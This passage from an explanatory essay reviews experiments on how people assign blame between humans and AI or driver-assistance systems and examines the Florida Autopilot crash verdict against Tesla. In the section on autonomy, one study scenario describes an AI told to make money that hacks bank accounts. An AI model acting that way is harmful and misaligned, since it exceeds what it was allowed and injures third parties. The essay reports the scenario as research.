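The one-action group was right to feel less responsible, since they could hardly have done anything else. Nobody could have prevented the tenth crash, but people with several actions to choose from still felt responsible for it, most likely because they did not know that all six would fail. When someone sincerely accepts the blame, as a driver did after a crash at Key Largo, Florida, that later went to court, investigators should remember that the person may be wrong about the choices they had.

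Psychologists call the feeling of producing an effect through one's own actions the "sense of agency." *Owning what one did not make*, a paper about creative work with AI, cites an experiment in which people working with a robot felt this less when they saw the robot as acting intentionally. The paper also distinguishes feeling less answerable from having fewer duties. A publisher still has to check a text that feels as if an AI wrote it, just as a driver who feels like a passenger still has to watch the road.

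An older explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task unconsciously leave part of the responsibility to the others. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, describes how this can also happen with automated systems and suggests it as one reason for automation bias. The drone experiment fits this explanation poorly, because felt responsibility did not fall step by step as the AI removed more options. But every group worked with the AI, so the experiment could not have detected a drop common to all of them.

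### A colleague or a machine

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite effect. In four studies, 1,801 people read about a two-member team that handled loan applications at a bank and had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. One member was always human, and the other was either an AI or another employee. The story did not show which member had caused the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility between the two with a slider.

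In every comparison, participants assigned the human more responsibility when the teammate was an AI. The difference ranged from 7 points out of 100 to 13 or 14, depending on which of two figures in the paper is correct. The difference appeared whether participants imagined themselves in the team or judged someone else, and whether the mistake was falsified client data or a wrong file number.

In the three studies that asked, participants who imagined working with a human colleague assigned themselves 41, 48 and 45 points, slightly less than half the blame, compared with 48, 59 and 56 when they imagined working with an AI. Part of the difference may be that people readily blame a colleague in part and find it harder to blame software, so the result does not mean that working with a machine makes people unusually willing to accept blame. The answers also varied more when the teammate was an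 AI, so a fair number of people probably put most of the blame on it, despite the averages.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to people seeing an AI as having little freedom to act differently. In the second study, ratings of autonomy accounted statistically for 5.3 points of a 12.2-point effect. This is suggestive, but participants gave both ratings after reading the same story, so one need not have caused the other. Two other explanations had less support. Participants did not feel their self-worth more threatened by an AI teammate, and how much of a mind they saw in the AI did not predict how they divided the responsibility.

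The studies have weaknesses as evidence about injuries. They used imagined office scenarios in a single industry, none of which involved an injury. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to an analysis plan before collecting the data.

A preregistered experiment with real money, reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), found a much smaller shift. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while a charity received 40. Some had first read advice written by a person or by GPT-4. Another 633 people then judged these choices and could give up some of their own money to reduce the chooser's payment.

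The judges assigned choosers who followed the advice 2 to 3 points more responsibility out of 100 when the advice came from the AI rather than a person. This small result is exploratory, because the preregistered plan concerned punishment. Punishment did not depend on who gave the advice. Judges spent 4.35 points on punishing a selfish choice that followed a person's advice and 4.33 on one that followed the AI's.

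The content of the advice mattered more. Judges spent 5.4 points on punishing selfish people who had received no advice. They spent less (4.3 points) on those whom an adviser had encouraged to be selfish, and more (6.1 points) on those who had ignored advice to be generous. If people judge carelessness in the same way, which the experiment did not test, they will judge a driver who overrode a correct warning more harshly than one whose car had no warning system.

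### Credit for a crash avoided

Many safety assistants only supply information, and people still hold them partly responsible. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, had 746 people each read one version of a story about a driver at a junction in poor visibility. Another car with priority is approaching. The driver's AI assistant is either off or informs the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Some versions end in a crash and others don't. Participants rated the driver and the assistant on a scale from −100 to 100.

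After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been active than if it had been off, and rated the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points above the assistant. When there was no crash, an active assistant lowered the driver's rating by 43 points and raised the assistant's by 137, making the two roughly equal. Participants gave an active assistant far more credit for avoiding a crash than blame when one happened, a difference of 86 points. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. Participants described the assistant as a tool, even though they had just rated it as partly responsible.

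Longin and colleagues suggest that people see an adviser as more in control when things go well. If this holds outside such stories, a maker gains more goodwill when its product prevents an accident than it loses when the product fails to prevent one. But the researchers tested the good and bad endings in separate stages with separately recruited participants, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap. The driver in the story also had the assistant's help, so the results are weaker evidence about cases where the assistant misses a danger and stays silent.

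In a follow-up with 194 people, a device without AI replaced the assistant, and the story always ended in a crash. Participants did not hold the device more responsible when it was active. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with a machine only if it has AI. The machine's ratings are good evidence for this, but the driver's ratings are weaker evidence. The driver's rating was 17 points lower when the ordinary device was active, compared with 28 points lower when the AI was active. The 17-point drop was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two drops could also easily be chance.

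### The user and the onlooker

For *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) recruited 30 pairs of engineering students. One student in each pair did the factory inspection task from Douer and Meyer's earlier experiments, first with one alert system and then with another, while the second student sat behind and watched. Afterwards both rated the first student's contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

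| Who rated | Weaker system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Onlookers | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Both users and onlookers recognized that the user contributed less with the better system, but the onlookers thought the difference was smaller. The weaker system was exactly as good as the users at telling defective items from intact ones, yet the users rated it as worse than themselves. They seem to have taken its errors as evidence that it worked badly, while attributing their own errors to bad luck.

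Douer and Meyer warn that managers may hold users responsible for bad outcomes even when the users were right to trust the system. The dairy interviews also support this warning, but this experiment supports it only modestly, because users and onlookers did not differ significantly overall and the questions were about contribution, not blame. The onlookers may even have been more accurate about the better system, since the users again interfered far more than they should have and their low rating probably understated their own contribution.

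People who have used a system may judge another user's responsibility much as they judge their own. In their 2019 experiments, Douer and Meyer asked people who had just used an aid to rate the responsibility of another person in the same position, and these ratings closely resembled the ones they gave themselves. A juror who has never used driver assistance lacks that experience and may judge a driver differently.

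Onlookers also seem to apply different tests to the human and the machine. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, showed 50 people 16 simulated commutes in which a woman and an AI shared the driving and arrived late. The commutes came in pairs that differed only in whether certain roads were congested, which the woman did not know when she set out. The car took the same route in both, but she would have arrived on time in only one of them if she had decided differently about who should drive.

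People still judged the woman by what would have happened if she had decided differently, but they judged the AI mainly by how much it had actually contributed to the delay. After a real injury, the human is usually easy to fault by the first standard. If the driver had looked up, she would have seen the lorry, which everyone now knows was there.

### Why the results differ

The experiments used different comparisons, and this explains more of the disagreement than anything else.

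| Experiment | Comparison | Human's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Faas and colleagues | One action left, against two or more | Lower |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | AI teammate, against human teammate | Higher by 7 to 14 points out of 100 |
| Leib and colleagues | Following an AI's advice, against following a person's | Higher by 2 to 3 points out of 100 |
| Longin and colleagues | AI assistant on, against off | Lower by 28 to 43 points on a 200-point scale |

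People give an AI assistant some of the blame for a crash, but less than they would give a person in its place. Researchers can therefore correctly report either that an AI reduces a driver's responsibility or that it increases it, depending on what they compare it with. Suppose people give a driver 90 points of blame when she drives alone, 75 when an AI assists her and 60 when a human co-driver does. The AI reduces her responsibility compared with driving alone, but increases it compared with having the co-driver.

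The drone experiment shows that the amount of choice left to the human also matters, but this is hard to isolate in written stories. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* used stories about legal decisions, and the versions with more AI involvement also gave the human reviewer less authority. Participants' ratings of the reviewer's control partly repeated what the story had told them, so the ratings cannot show whether the AI's involvement or the reviewer's reduced authority changed their judgment.

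When an AI seems autonomous, people may blame it more than its user. In an experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. The 50 participants blamed the AI more than the user. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the harm (68 points to 38). People judge robots similarly. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes a study in which people gave more credit or blame to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when that behaviour had not directly contributed to the result.

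In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read about crashes caused by a driver's mistake, and they blamed machines driving alone more than humans who made the same mistakes. This result provides little evidence about blame when a human driver has to supervise the car, because no driver in these stories, human or machine, had anyone to share the blame with.

A safety assistant usually leaves the decision to its user, so we would expect people to see it as having little autonomy and to hold the user mainly responsible. This seems to be true of chatbots. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) read about chatbots behaving badly, and in every scenario some of them blamed the human in the conversation, usually for not understanding what the software could do. One participant thought the user "did not give clear parameters". Others blamed the developer.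 It would be harsh to blame the patient in Bean and colleagues' trial for giving unclear parameters, because that patient did not know that the severity of a headache mattered.

### Mock jurors

Ratings on a slider differ from a verdict because a jury has to divide the fault among parties who can pay. Nguyen and colleagues studied this division directly. More than a third of their mock jurors had assigned fault to the AI when they could, so the researchers compared how jurors divided the fault when the AI was no longer on the list. They call this problem "blame leakage" and relate it to the worry that the nearest human ends up with too much of the blame.

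Lawyers on both sides therefore have reason to care how the verdict form is worded. A juror who thinks the chatbot was 30% at fault might assign that whole 30% to its maker or divide it among all the remaining parties, including the injured user.

People can also divide blame and payment differently. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by a machine but expected the developers to pay more. In medicine, Longin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fully autonomous AI shared responsibility with the doctor supervising it. Neither finding settles how a jury would treat a doctor who accepts or rejects an assistant's advice, since that doctor has far more control than the supervisor of an autonomous system.

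### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it or predict its behaviour. A system that learns from data may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so when it harms someone, there may be nobody who deserves the blame.

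*Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) applies the argument to chatbots that people consult about their health or relationships. The user feels that a counsellor is giving advice, but the software has no intentions and cannot be held accountable. Responsibility is spread among the model's designers, the company providing the service, regulators and the user.

Experiments can show whether people find someone to blame, though not whether anyone deserves it. Participants in these studies nearly always did, blaming drivers, users, makers and even the software. The result closest to a responsibility gap came from the one-action group in the drone experiment, who felt less responsible while their rating of the developer's responsibility stayed the same. Some responsibility seems to have gone to the AI, which cannot compensate an injured person, or to nobody. This is only weak evidence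 of a gap, because the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

The argument is weak because it requires people to predict a particular wrong answer. A maker can foresee that kind of wrong answer without foreseeing the exact one. Anyone who had run the January test of ChatGPT Health could have expected its next failure on worsening asthma, even if no engineer could explain why the model produced those words. Bertina and Shakeri acknowledge that design decisions, training data and safety tuning shape a chatbot's behaviour, and people are responsible for all of these. The remaining gap consists of errors that reasonable testing would not have revealed, which are real but far fewer than the errors nobody can explain.

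Another reply comes from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that current AI systems act under human supervision, so the human and the machine act together. He concludes that responsibility should follow the rules for people who act together, where one person can be responsible for what a partner did. *Instrumental Robots* accepts that these systems have a supervised kind of agency but treats them as sophisticated instruments rather than partners. On this view, people who use an AI are responsible much as they would be with any other instrument.

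In both replies some human is responsible, but it is still hard to say which one. A car with driver assistance has a driver who supervises it on the road and a company that designed it, trained it and can change it overnight. If "the human in charge" simply means the person who was there, closing the responsibility gap means putting the burden on the driver.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this danger a "moral crumple zone." Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the company behind it. Porter and colleagues' "liability sink" is the legal version of this idea.

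In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people blame drivers even when they recognise that the drivers could do little to prevent the crash. In their story, a car has driven itself successfully for a long time when it meets an unfamiliar situation and tells the driver to take over at once. The driver fails to, and the car crashes. In one version the driver had been paying full attention, and in the others the driver had been looking at the car's entertainment screen or daydreaming, for a shorter or longer time.

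The 238 participants included in the analysis understood that a distracted driver is less aware of the road and less able to take control, but they still blamed the driver most. In the statistical model, the car's responsibility rating was about 65 points lower than the driver's on a 100-point scale, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points lower. When participants rated the driver's ability lower, they did not blame the driver less or the manufacturer more. They blamed daydreaming drivers about as much as those who had chosen to use the screen.

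Beckers and colleagues argue that responsibility should fall as ability falls, and that these judgments are therefore unreasonable. This is unconvincing for the driver who was reading news articles. Being less able to avoid a crash does not excuse a drunk driver, because the driver chose to become less able. The argument is stronger for the daydreaming driver, since people cannot simply decide to keep their minds from wandering while they watch a car drive itself for an hour. It is strongest for the attentive driver, whom participants blamed less than the distracted drivers but still more than the car or its maker.

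Many participants' comments made an argument about role responsibility: drivers had chosen to use the system, knew from the manual that they had to supervise it, and had not done so. The question had asked only how far each party was "responsible for the accident", so people who answered in terms of duty did not contradict their own ratings of ability. But they may have underestimated how hard the duty is. Of the 250 people recruited, 201 never or rarely drove a car with this kind of automation, and the story did not mention the research on vigilance.

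The supervisor's role itself seems to attract blame. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held the supervisor more responsible for an AI's wrongful act, and the other potentially liable parties less responsible, when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. A company that describes its product as supervised may therefore shift blame from itself to the user, even if no one could supervise the product well.

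People do not always blame the nearest human, however. An active assistant reduced the driver's blame in Longin and colleagues' story, and people blamed the AI that hacked bank accounts more than its user. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine, and that the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. Similarly, participants in the driving experiment whose comments pointed out the manufacturer's shortcomings assigned more responsibility to it and less to the driver. Evidence that a manufacturer fell short of a standard may therefore help an injured driver more than evidence that the driver was in a poor position to react, which people seem to accept without changing their judgment.

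Defenders of the usual verdict argue that drivers agreed to supervise. This has some force against a driver who picked up a phone, but much less against one who was watching and had a second or two to respond, because agreeing to supervise does not make a driver able to respond that quickly. Defenders also argue that drivers will watch the road less if they can blame the car, but the experiments on accountability found that the prospect of blame keeps people attentive only sometimes. Blaming the driver also does nothing to make the manufacturer give the next driver more time.

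## Dividing fault in law: general rules and the driver-assistance cases

Jurors have their own intuitions about blame, but a judge gives them narrower questions to answer. Did the defendant owe the injured person a duty of care? Was the defendant careless, or was its product defective or sold without a proper warning? Did that failure cause the injury, even if someone misused the product? If several parties were at fault, what was each one's share? A claim fails if the answer to any of the first three questions is no, so a maker can win before the jury compares its fault with the driver's.

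The details differ between American states. Florida's rules are the most relevant because a federal jury there returned the first verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

### The duty to warn with care

Someone who sees a stranger walking towards a hidden hole usually has no legal duty to call out. But a person or company that sets up a warning and lets others depend on it can owe them a legal duty.

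In the classic case *Erie R. Co. v. Stewart* (1930), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit considered the claim of Stewart, a passenger in a truck hit by a train at a Cleveland crossing. The railroad had long kept a watchman there, although no law required one. That day he was inside his hut or just outside it, and he gave no warning until it was too late. Stewart knew about the watchman and took his absence as an assurance that it was safe to cross.

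In *Erie R. Co. v. Stewart*, a railroad lost its argument that a precaution it had adopted voluntarily could not create a duty. According to LexPlug's case summary, a company must maintain a voluntary precaution with reasonable care if the public knows about it and relies on it. If the company fails someone who relied on the precaution and cannot explain why, a judge may rule that the company was negligent without leaving the question to the jury.

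The railroad also argued that Stewart had been careless himself. The court answered that a missing flagman gives travellers "a qualified assurance of safety", and it left the jury to decide whether he had been careless. Stewart's reliance on the flagman's absence gave the railroad a duty towards him and made it harder to call him careless. But the assurance was only qualified, so presumably a traveller who hears the train coming can't ignore it just because nobody is waving a flag.

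The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle to a lighthouse in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955). A tug had run aground on Chandeleur Island on 1 October 1951, and seawater did $62,659.70 of damage to a cargo of fertiliser. The companies that bore the loss alleged that the light was out because of a loose connection, which the Coast Guard had missed when it last inspected the light on 7 September. The lower courts dismissed the claim, but the Supreme Court reversed them by five votes to four. It decided only that the claim could go ahead if the allegations were true.

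Most of the opinion is about when people can sue the government. The Court treated the duty as "hornbook tort law", meaning law settled enough to be in student textbooks. The Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it chose to and sailors relied on the light, it had to take due care to keep the light working, notice if it went out, and then repair it or warn sailors.

These duties fit software well. In the invented case of Ana, the mountain guide, the avalanche app's original malfunction may have been nobody's doing, but leaving guides for two days to read an old rating as current is very close to leaving a lighthouse dark.

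Makers usually reply that they told users not to depend on the product. The four dissenting judges made a similar point about the lighthouse, since an official list had told navigators that nobody watched this light, but the majority let the claim proceed. A disclaimer can still matter because it affects what a reasonable person would rely on. It matters less when the product's name and advertising encourage the reliance that the small print forbids. The duty also covers only the warning that people had reason to expect. If a maker clearly sells a collision alarm for cars ahead in the same lane, a driver can't reasonably take its silence to mean that there is no cyclist at a junction.

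### Carelessness, defects and warnings

In a negligence claim, an injured person who has established a duty must also prove that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. Hand's formula is an attempt to make that comparison precise. The injured person may instead have a claim under strict product liability, which requires proof that the product was defective but not that anyone at the company was careless. A car is clearly a product, but it is less clear whether a chatbot's answer is one.

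The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued before the Tesla trial, explains Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced or avoided the danger, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The jury must judge the design by the technology that existed when the maker built the product, and the maker is not required to sell a product that can never hurt anyone.

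A test based on what buyers expect and a test based on whether the maker could reasonably have made the design safer can give different results for a safety assistant. Suppose a lane-keeping system works well on motorways, but drivers can also switch it on in a village, and the advertisements show someone doing so. Buyers may then expect it to be safe in villages, which is enough for the first test even if no better sensor existed. Under the second test, the injured person would have to show that the maker could reasonably have prevented the system from working outside motorways.

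Poor warnings can also make a product defective. The maker has no duty to warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about. When a warning is required, Florida courts expect it to say what may happen if people disobey the instructions, such as serious injury or death, and instructions alone are not enough. Someone who never read a warning usually cannot challenge its wording, because they would not have read a better one either. An exception applies if the maker's own choices kept the person from reading it.

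Misuse does not automatically defeat a claim, because the maker has to allow for carelessness it could foresee. After decades of experiments on complacency, a maker can hardly argue that a driver's inattention was unforeseeable. It can still argue that no reasonable design would have kept the driver attentive.

The defect must also have caused the injury. In Florida, this means the injury would not have happened without the defect, and the defect was a substantial factor in it. A substantial factor need not be the only cause or even the main one, so proving that a driver was careless does not clear the maker. But if the evidence shows at best an even chance that the defect caused the injury, the judge must rule for the defendant.

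The jury applies comparative fault last, dividing 100 percentage points among everyone it finds at fault. This does not reduce a blameless bystander's damages, although in Florida each defendant pays only its own share of them. An injured person who was partly at fault loses at least their own percentage of the damages.

### The crash at Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, after dark, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, a two-lane country road with almost no lighting. He had switched on Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and managed its speed. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62.

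The driver then dropped his phone and reached down for it as the car approached a T-junction. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or apply its emergency brakes. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

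McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at 62 mph.

The car's records show that Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention in the roughly three months he had owned it. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot. On his last drive, he had already had one lockout and five audible warnings. The display showed a warning 66 seconds before the impact that cruise control would not brake because he was overriding it with the accelerator. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, which did not help McGee because he was reaching for a phone.

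Tesla could use these records to argue that the driver had ignored repeated warnings. The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides's family, could use them to argue that Tesla had recorded his misuse for three months and given him a lockout he could cancel at the roadside.

McGee's testimony also helped both sides. He accepted that the car was not self-driving and that it was his job to react to stop signs. But he said he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes, and that he had expected it to stop for a parked car. Judge Beth Bloom reasoned that these statements could both be true, comparing McGee to a captain who is responsible for the voyage but may still trust the first mate to step in.

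A driver who has killed someone has a reason to share the blame, so testimony of this kind needs other support. McGee's statement at the scene, before any lawsuit, provides a little. He told officers that he had been using cruise control when he looked down, which suggests that he connected the two, though he did not say that he had expected the car to brake for him.

### The foot on the accelerator, and the other arguments

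The plaintiffs said the design was defective in three ways. First, the software let McGee use Autopilot's steering function on a county road, although the owner's manual restricted it to highways and limited-access roads. Cadillac's rival system, Super Cruise, already blocked such use, and US accident investigators had recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other makers restrict their systems. Second, Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, as the federal road safety regulator later concluded. Third, the car detected the obstacles but neither warned McGee nor braked.

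Tesla's best-known answer, set out in its post-trial motion (Tesla, 2025), was that McGee had overridden the cruise control by holding down the accelerator, and that no car in the world would have stopped while its driver was doing so. Both sides agreed that the car was still steering, because Autopilot stays on while the driver presses the pedal up to 20% of the way and McGee had not pressed it further. They disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had disabled Autopilot's speed control and the emergency brakes.

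The emergency brakes and the collision warning could both operate at up to 90 mph. Tesla said they were built to respond to a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not to the side of a parked one. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought the car had malfunctioned but could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed separately.

Even if Tesla was right about the pedal, that explains only why the car did not brake, not why a driver with 23 lockouts could use Autopilot on a road the manual ruled out. Tesla's better argument against those two theories was about causation. People reach for phones in ordinary cars, and drivers without Autopilot had also run the stop sign at that junction. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that switching Autopilot off would not have stopped McGee from speeding. Cummings admitted that it would be speculative to say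 whether McGee would have been using his phone without Autopilot.

Judge Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida let the jury decide. She found enough evidence that the design had made drivers, including McGee, complacent, and held that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out every other possibility. She was right that nobody could prove what McGee would have done in a different car. That still leaves a gap in the evidence, and records of how he drove with Autopilot off would have been the best way to narrow it.

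Tesla said it had no duty to warn McGee, since every licensed driver knows the danger of not watching the road. Judge Bloom asked instead whether it is obvious that a driver cannot rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. She pointed to the product's name and to claims by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. She was right to separate the two dangers, because people know from experience what happens when they look away in an ordinary car but have no easy way to find out how often an assistant will miss something. Her evidence that the name confused people was weaker. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

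The messages on the display told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but did not mention injury or death, and Judge Bloom considered them closer to instructions than warnings. The manual did mention death, and its warnings seemed accurate, but McGee had never read it. The judge left the jury to decide whether Tesla had made the manual too hard to reach by putting it on the car's touchscreen.

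She dismissed two other claims. The manufacturing defect claim failed because the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car departed from Tesla's design. She dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim because Benavides and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla said, even if McGee had believed it. Bystanders are in a weaker position than Stewart was in this respect, but strict liability helps them because it does not require them to have relied on the product.

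### From $129 million to $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable, assigning 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee. McGee was no longer a defendant because he had settled with the plaintiffs. *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, an analysis by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, gives the damages as $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla owed a third of each.

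| | Jury's figure | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| All compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.6 million |

The other $86.4 million of compensation was McGee's share, and the plaintiffs could not collect it from Tesla. McGee's share of the fault did not reduce the punitive damages, which are meant to punish Tesla for its own conduct. They make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes.

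Punitive damages require much stronger proof than compensation. According to Hanson Bridgett, the jury had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, meaning conduct so reckless that it shows conscious disregard for people's safety. A defective design alone would not have justified punitive damages.

### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August.

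Business groups have supported Tesla on liability. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect a car to restrict where they used Autopilot, watch them with a camera, or brake for hazards outside the lane. It adds that a car built to brake for such hazards would also brake for ones that did not exist, and might be hit from behind as a result. This trade-off between misses and false alarms is a fair objection to the braking theory. It does not apply to the other two theories, because restricting where Autopilot can be used and monitoring drivers with a camera would not make the car brake for hazards that do not exist.

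Tesla also wants a new trial because jurors heard about other crashes, Musk's predictions and missing crash data. Tesla says in its motion that Judge Bloom had already rejected the accusation that it acted in bad faith over the data. But Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that she sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

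The $200 million in punitive damages seems more likely to be overturned than the finding of liability. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues in its brief that Florida does not allow punitive damages when a carmaker met industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, and was not mainly at fault. Its strongest precedent is *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court in 2025 rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Tesla says a federal court applying Florida law must follow that decision unless the facts differ.

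The foundation also sees a tension in punishing a company after a trial about strict liability, which requires no fault. This argument is less persuasive because the jury had separate instructions on recklessness. Still, a company that tested and revised its attention warnings, as the foundation says Tesla did, falls some way short of the standard that Florida courts compare to manslaughter. But Tesla also knew of McGee's 23 lockouts and did not close the loophole.

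Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensation, so whether the award exceeds the cap depends on which compensation figure is used. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, which would let the award stand. Tesla wants the court to multiply only Tesla's share, as do the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia in a separate brief. Tesla and the foundation also argue that the US Constitution sets an even lower limit, equal to Tesla's share.

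| If the court finds Tesla liable and allows | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The jury's award | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| The same amount as Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.6 million |

If Tesla wins on the cap, the division of fault will matter more in future cases. With damages this large, each percentage point of fault that a jury moved from the maker to the driver would reduce the compensation the maker owes by $1.3 million and the maximum punitive damages by $3.9 million.

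Legislators may also change the rules. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but according to Electrek, its sponsor can file it again.

### If the driver had been the one hurt

Benavides and Angulo had done nothing wrong. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that this is unusual, because most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver.

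Suppose McGee had instead hit a tree, suffered injuries worth $10 million and sued Tesla. If the jury had again put 67% of the fault on him, he would recover Tesla's 33%, or $3.3 million, under a pure comparative rule. But most American states bar an injured person from recovering anything if he was more at fault than the other side, so in those states he would get nothing. A few states still follow the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault by the injured person defeats the claim.

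| Rule | Driver 67% at fault | Driver 50% at fault | Driver 10% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $3.3 million | $5 million | $9 million |
| No recovery above half | $0 | $5 million | $9 million |
| No recovery with any fault | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In some states with the middle rule, a driver who was exactly 50% at fault also gets nothing. Florida had the pure rule when the plaintiffs sued. In March 2023 it adopted the middle rule for most negligence cases, barring recovery by anyone more than 50% at fault, so someone in McGee's position who is hurt there today would probably recover nothing.

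The bar means that small differences in the evidence can greatly change what a driver recovers. In a state that bars recovery only when the driver's fault exceeds half, a driver at 50% recovers $5 million and a driver at 51% recovers nothing. No jury can measure fault that finely, so the wording of the verdict form could decide a close case, as could one more piece of evidence against the maker, such as proof that drivers could easily cancel a lockout.

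The bar also weakens the maker's incentive to improve the design. If juries usually put most of the blame on drivers, a maker will pay nothing to most of the drivers its product helps to injure, even when the jury finds the product defective. It will pay mainly when the victim is a passenger or a bystander. The pure rule already makes people who are mostly responsible for their own injuries bear most of the loss. This weakens the likely defense of the bar, that such people should not profit from their injuries.

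A jury might not have chosen 67% again. Jurors might have been more lenient with McGee if they could see that he was badly hurt, or harsher because he was asking for money after driving while looking at the floor.

### Tesla's wins in 2023

Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot in California in 2023. In April, a Los Angeles jury rejected the claim of Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into the central reservation of a city street. Tesla pointed out that it had told drivers not to use Autopilot on city streets. In October, a Riverside jury decided by nine votes to three that a Model 3 had no manufacturing defect. The car had left a highway at about 65 mph and hit a tree, killing its driver, Micah Lee, and seriously injuring two passengers. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that Autopilot might not have been on. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over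 Autopilot Defects* treats Lee's case as one that Tesla won by blaming the driver.

In both cases, the jurors did not accept that the product was at fault, so they never had to decide how to divide the blame. California has pure comparative fault, so Hsu could have recovered something even if she had been mostly to blame.

Three trials are too few to show that juries favor bystanders over drivers, and two of the injured people in the Riverside case were passengers. The legal theories also differed. The Riverside jury considered whether something was wrong with that particular car, the kind of claim that Judge Bloom threw out in Florida. The Florida jury considered whether Autopilot's design invited misuse, which the plaintiffs could argue without showing that anything in the car had broken. They could also draw on a federal investigation that ended in 2024. An injured driver with the same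 evidence might do better than Hsu did.

### The UK's line between driving and supervising

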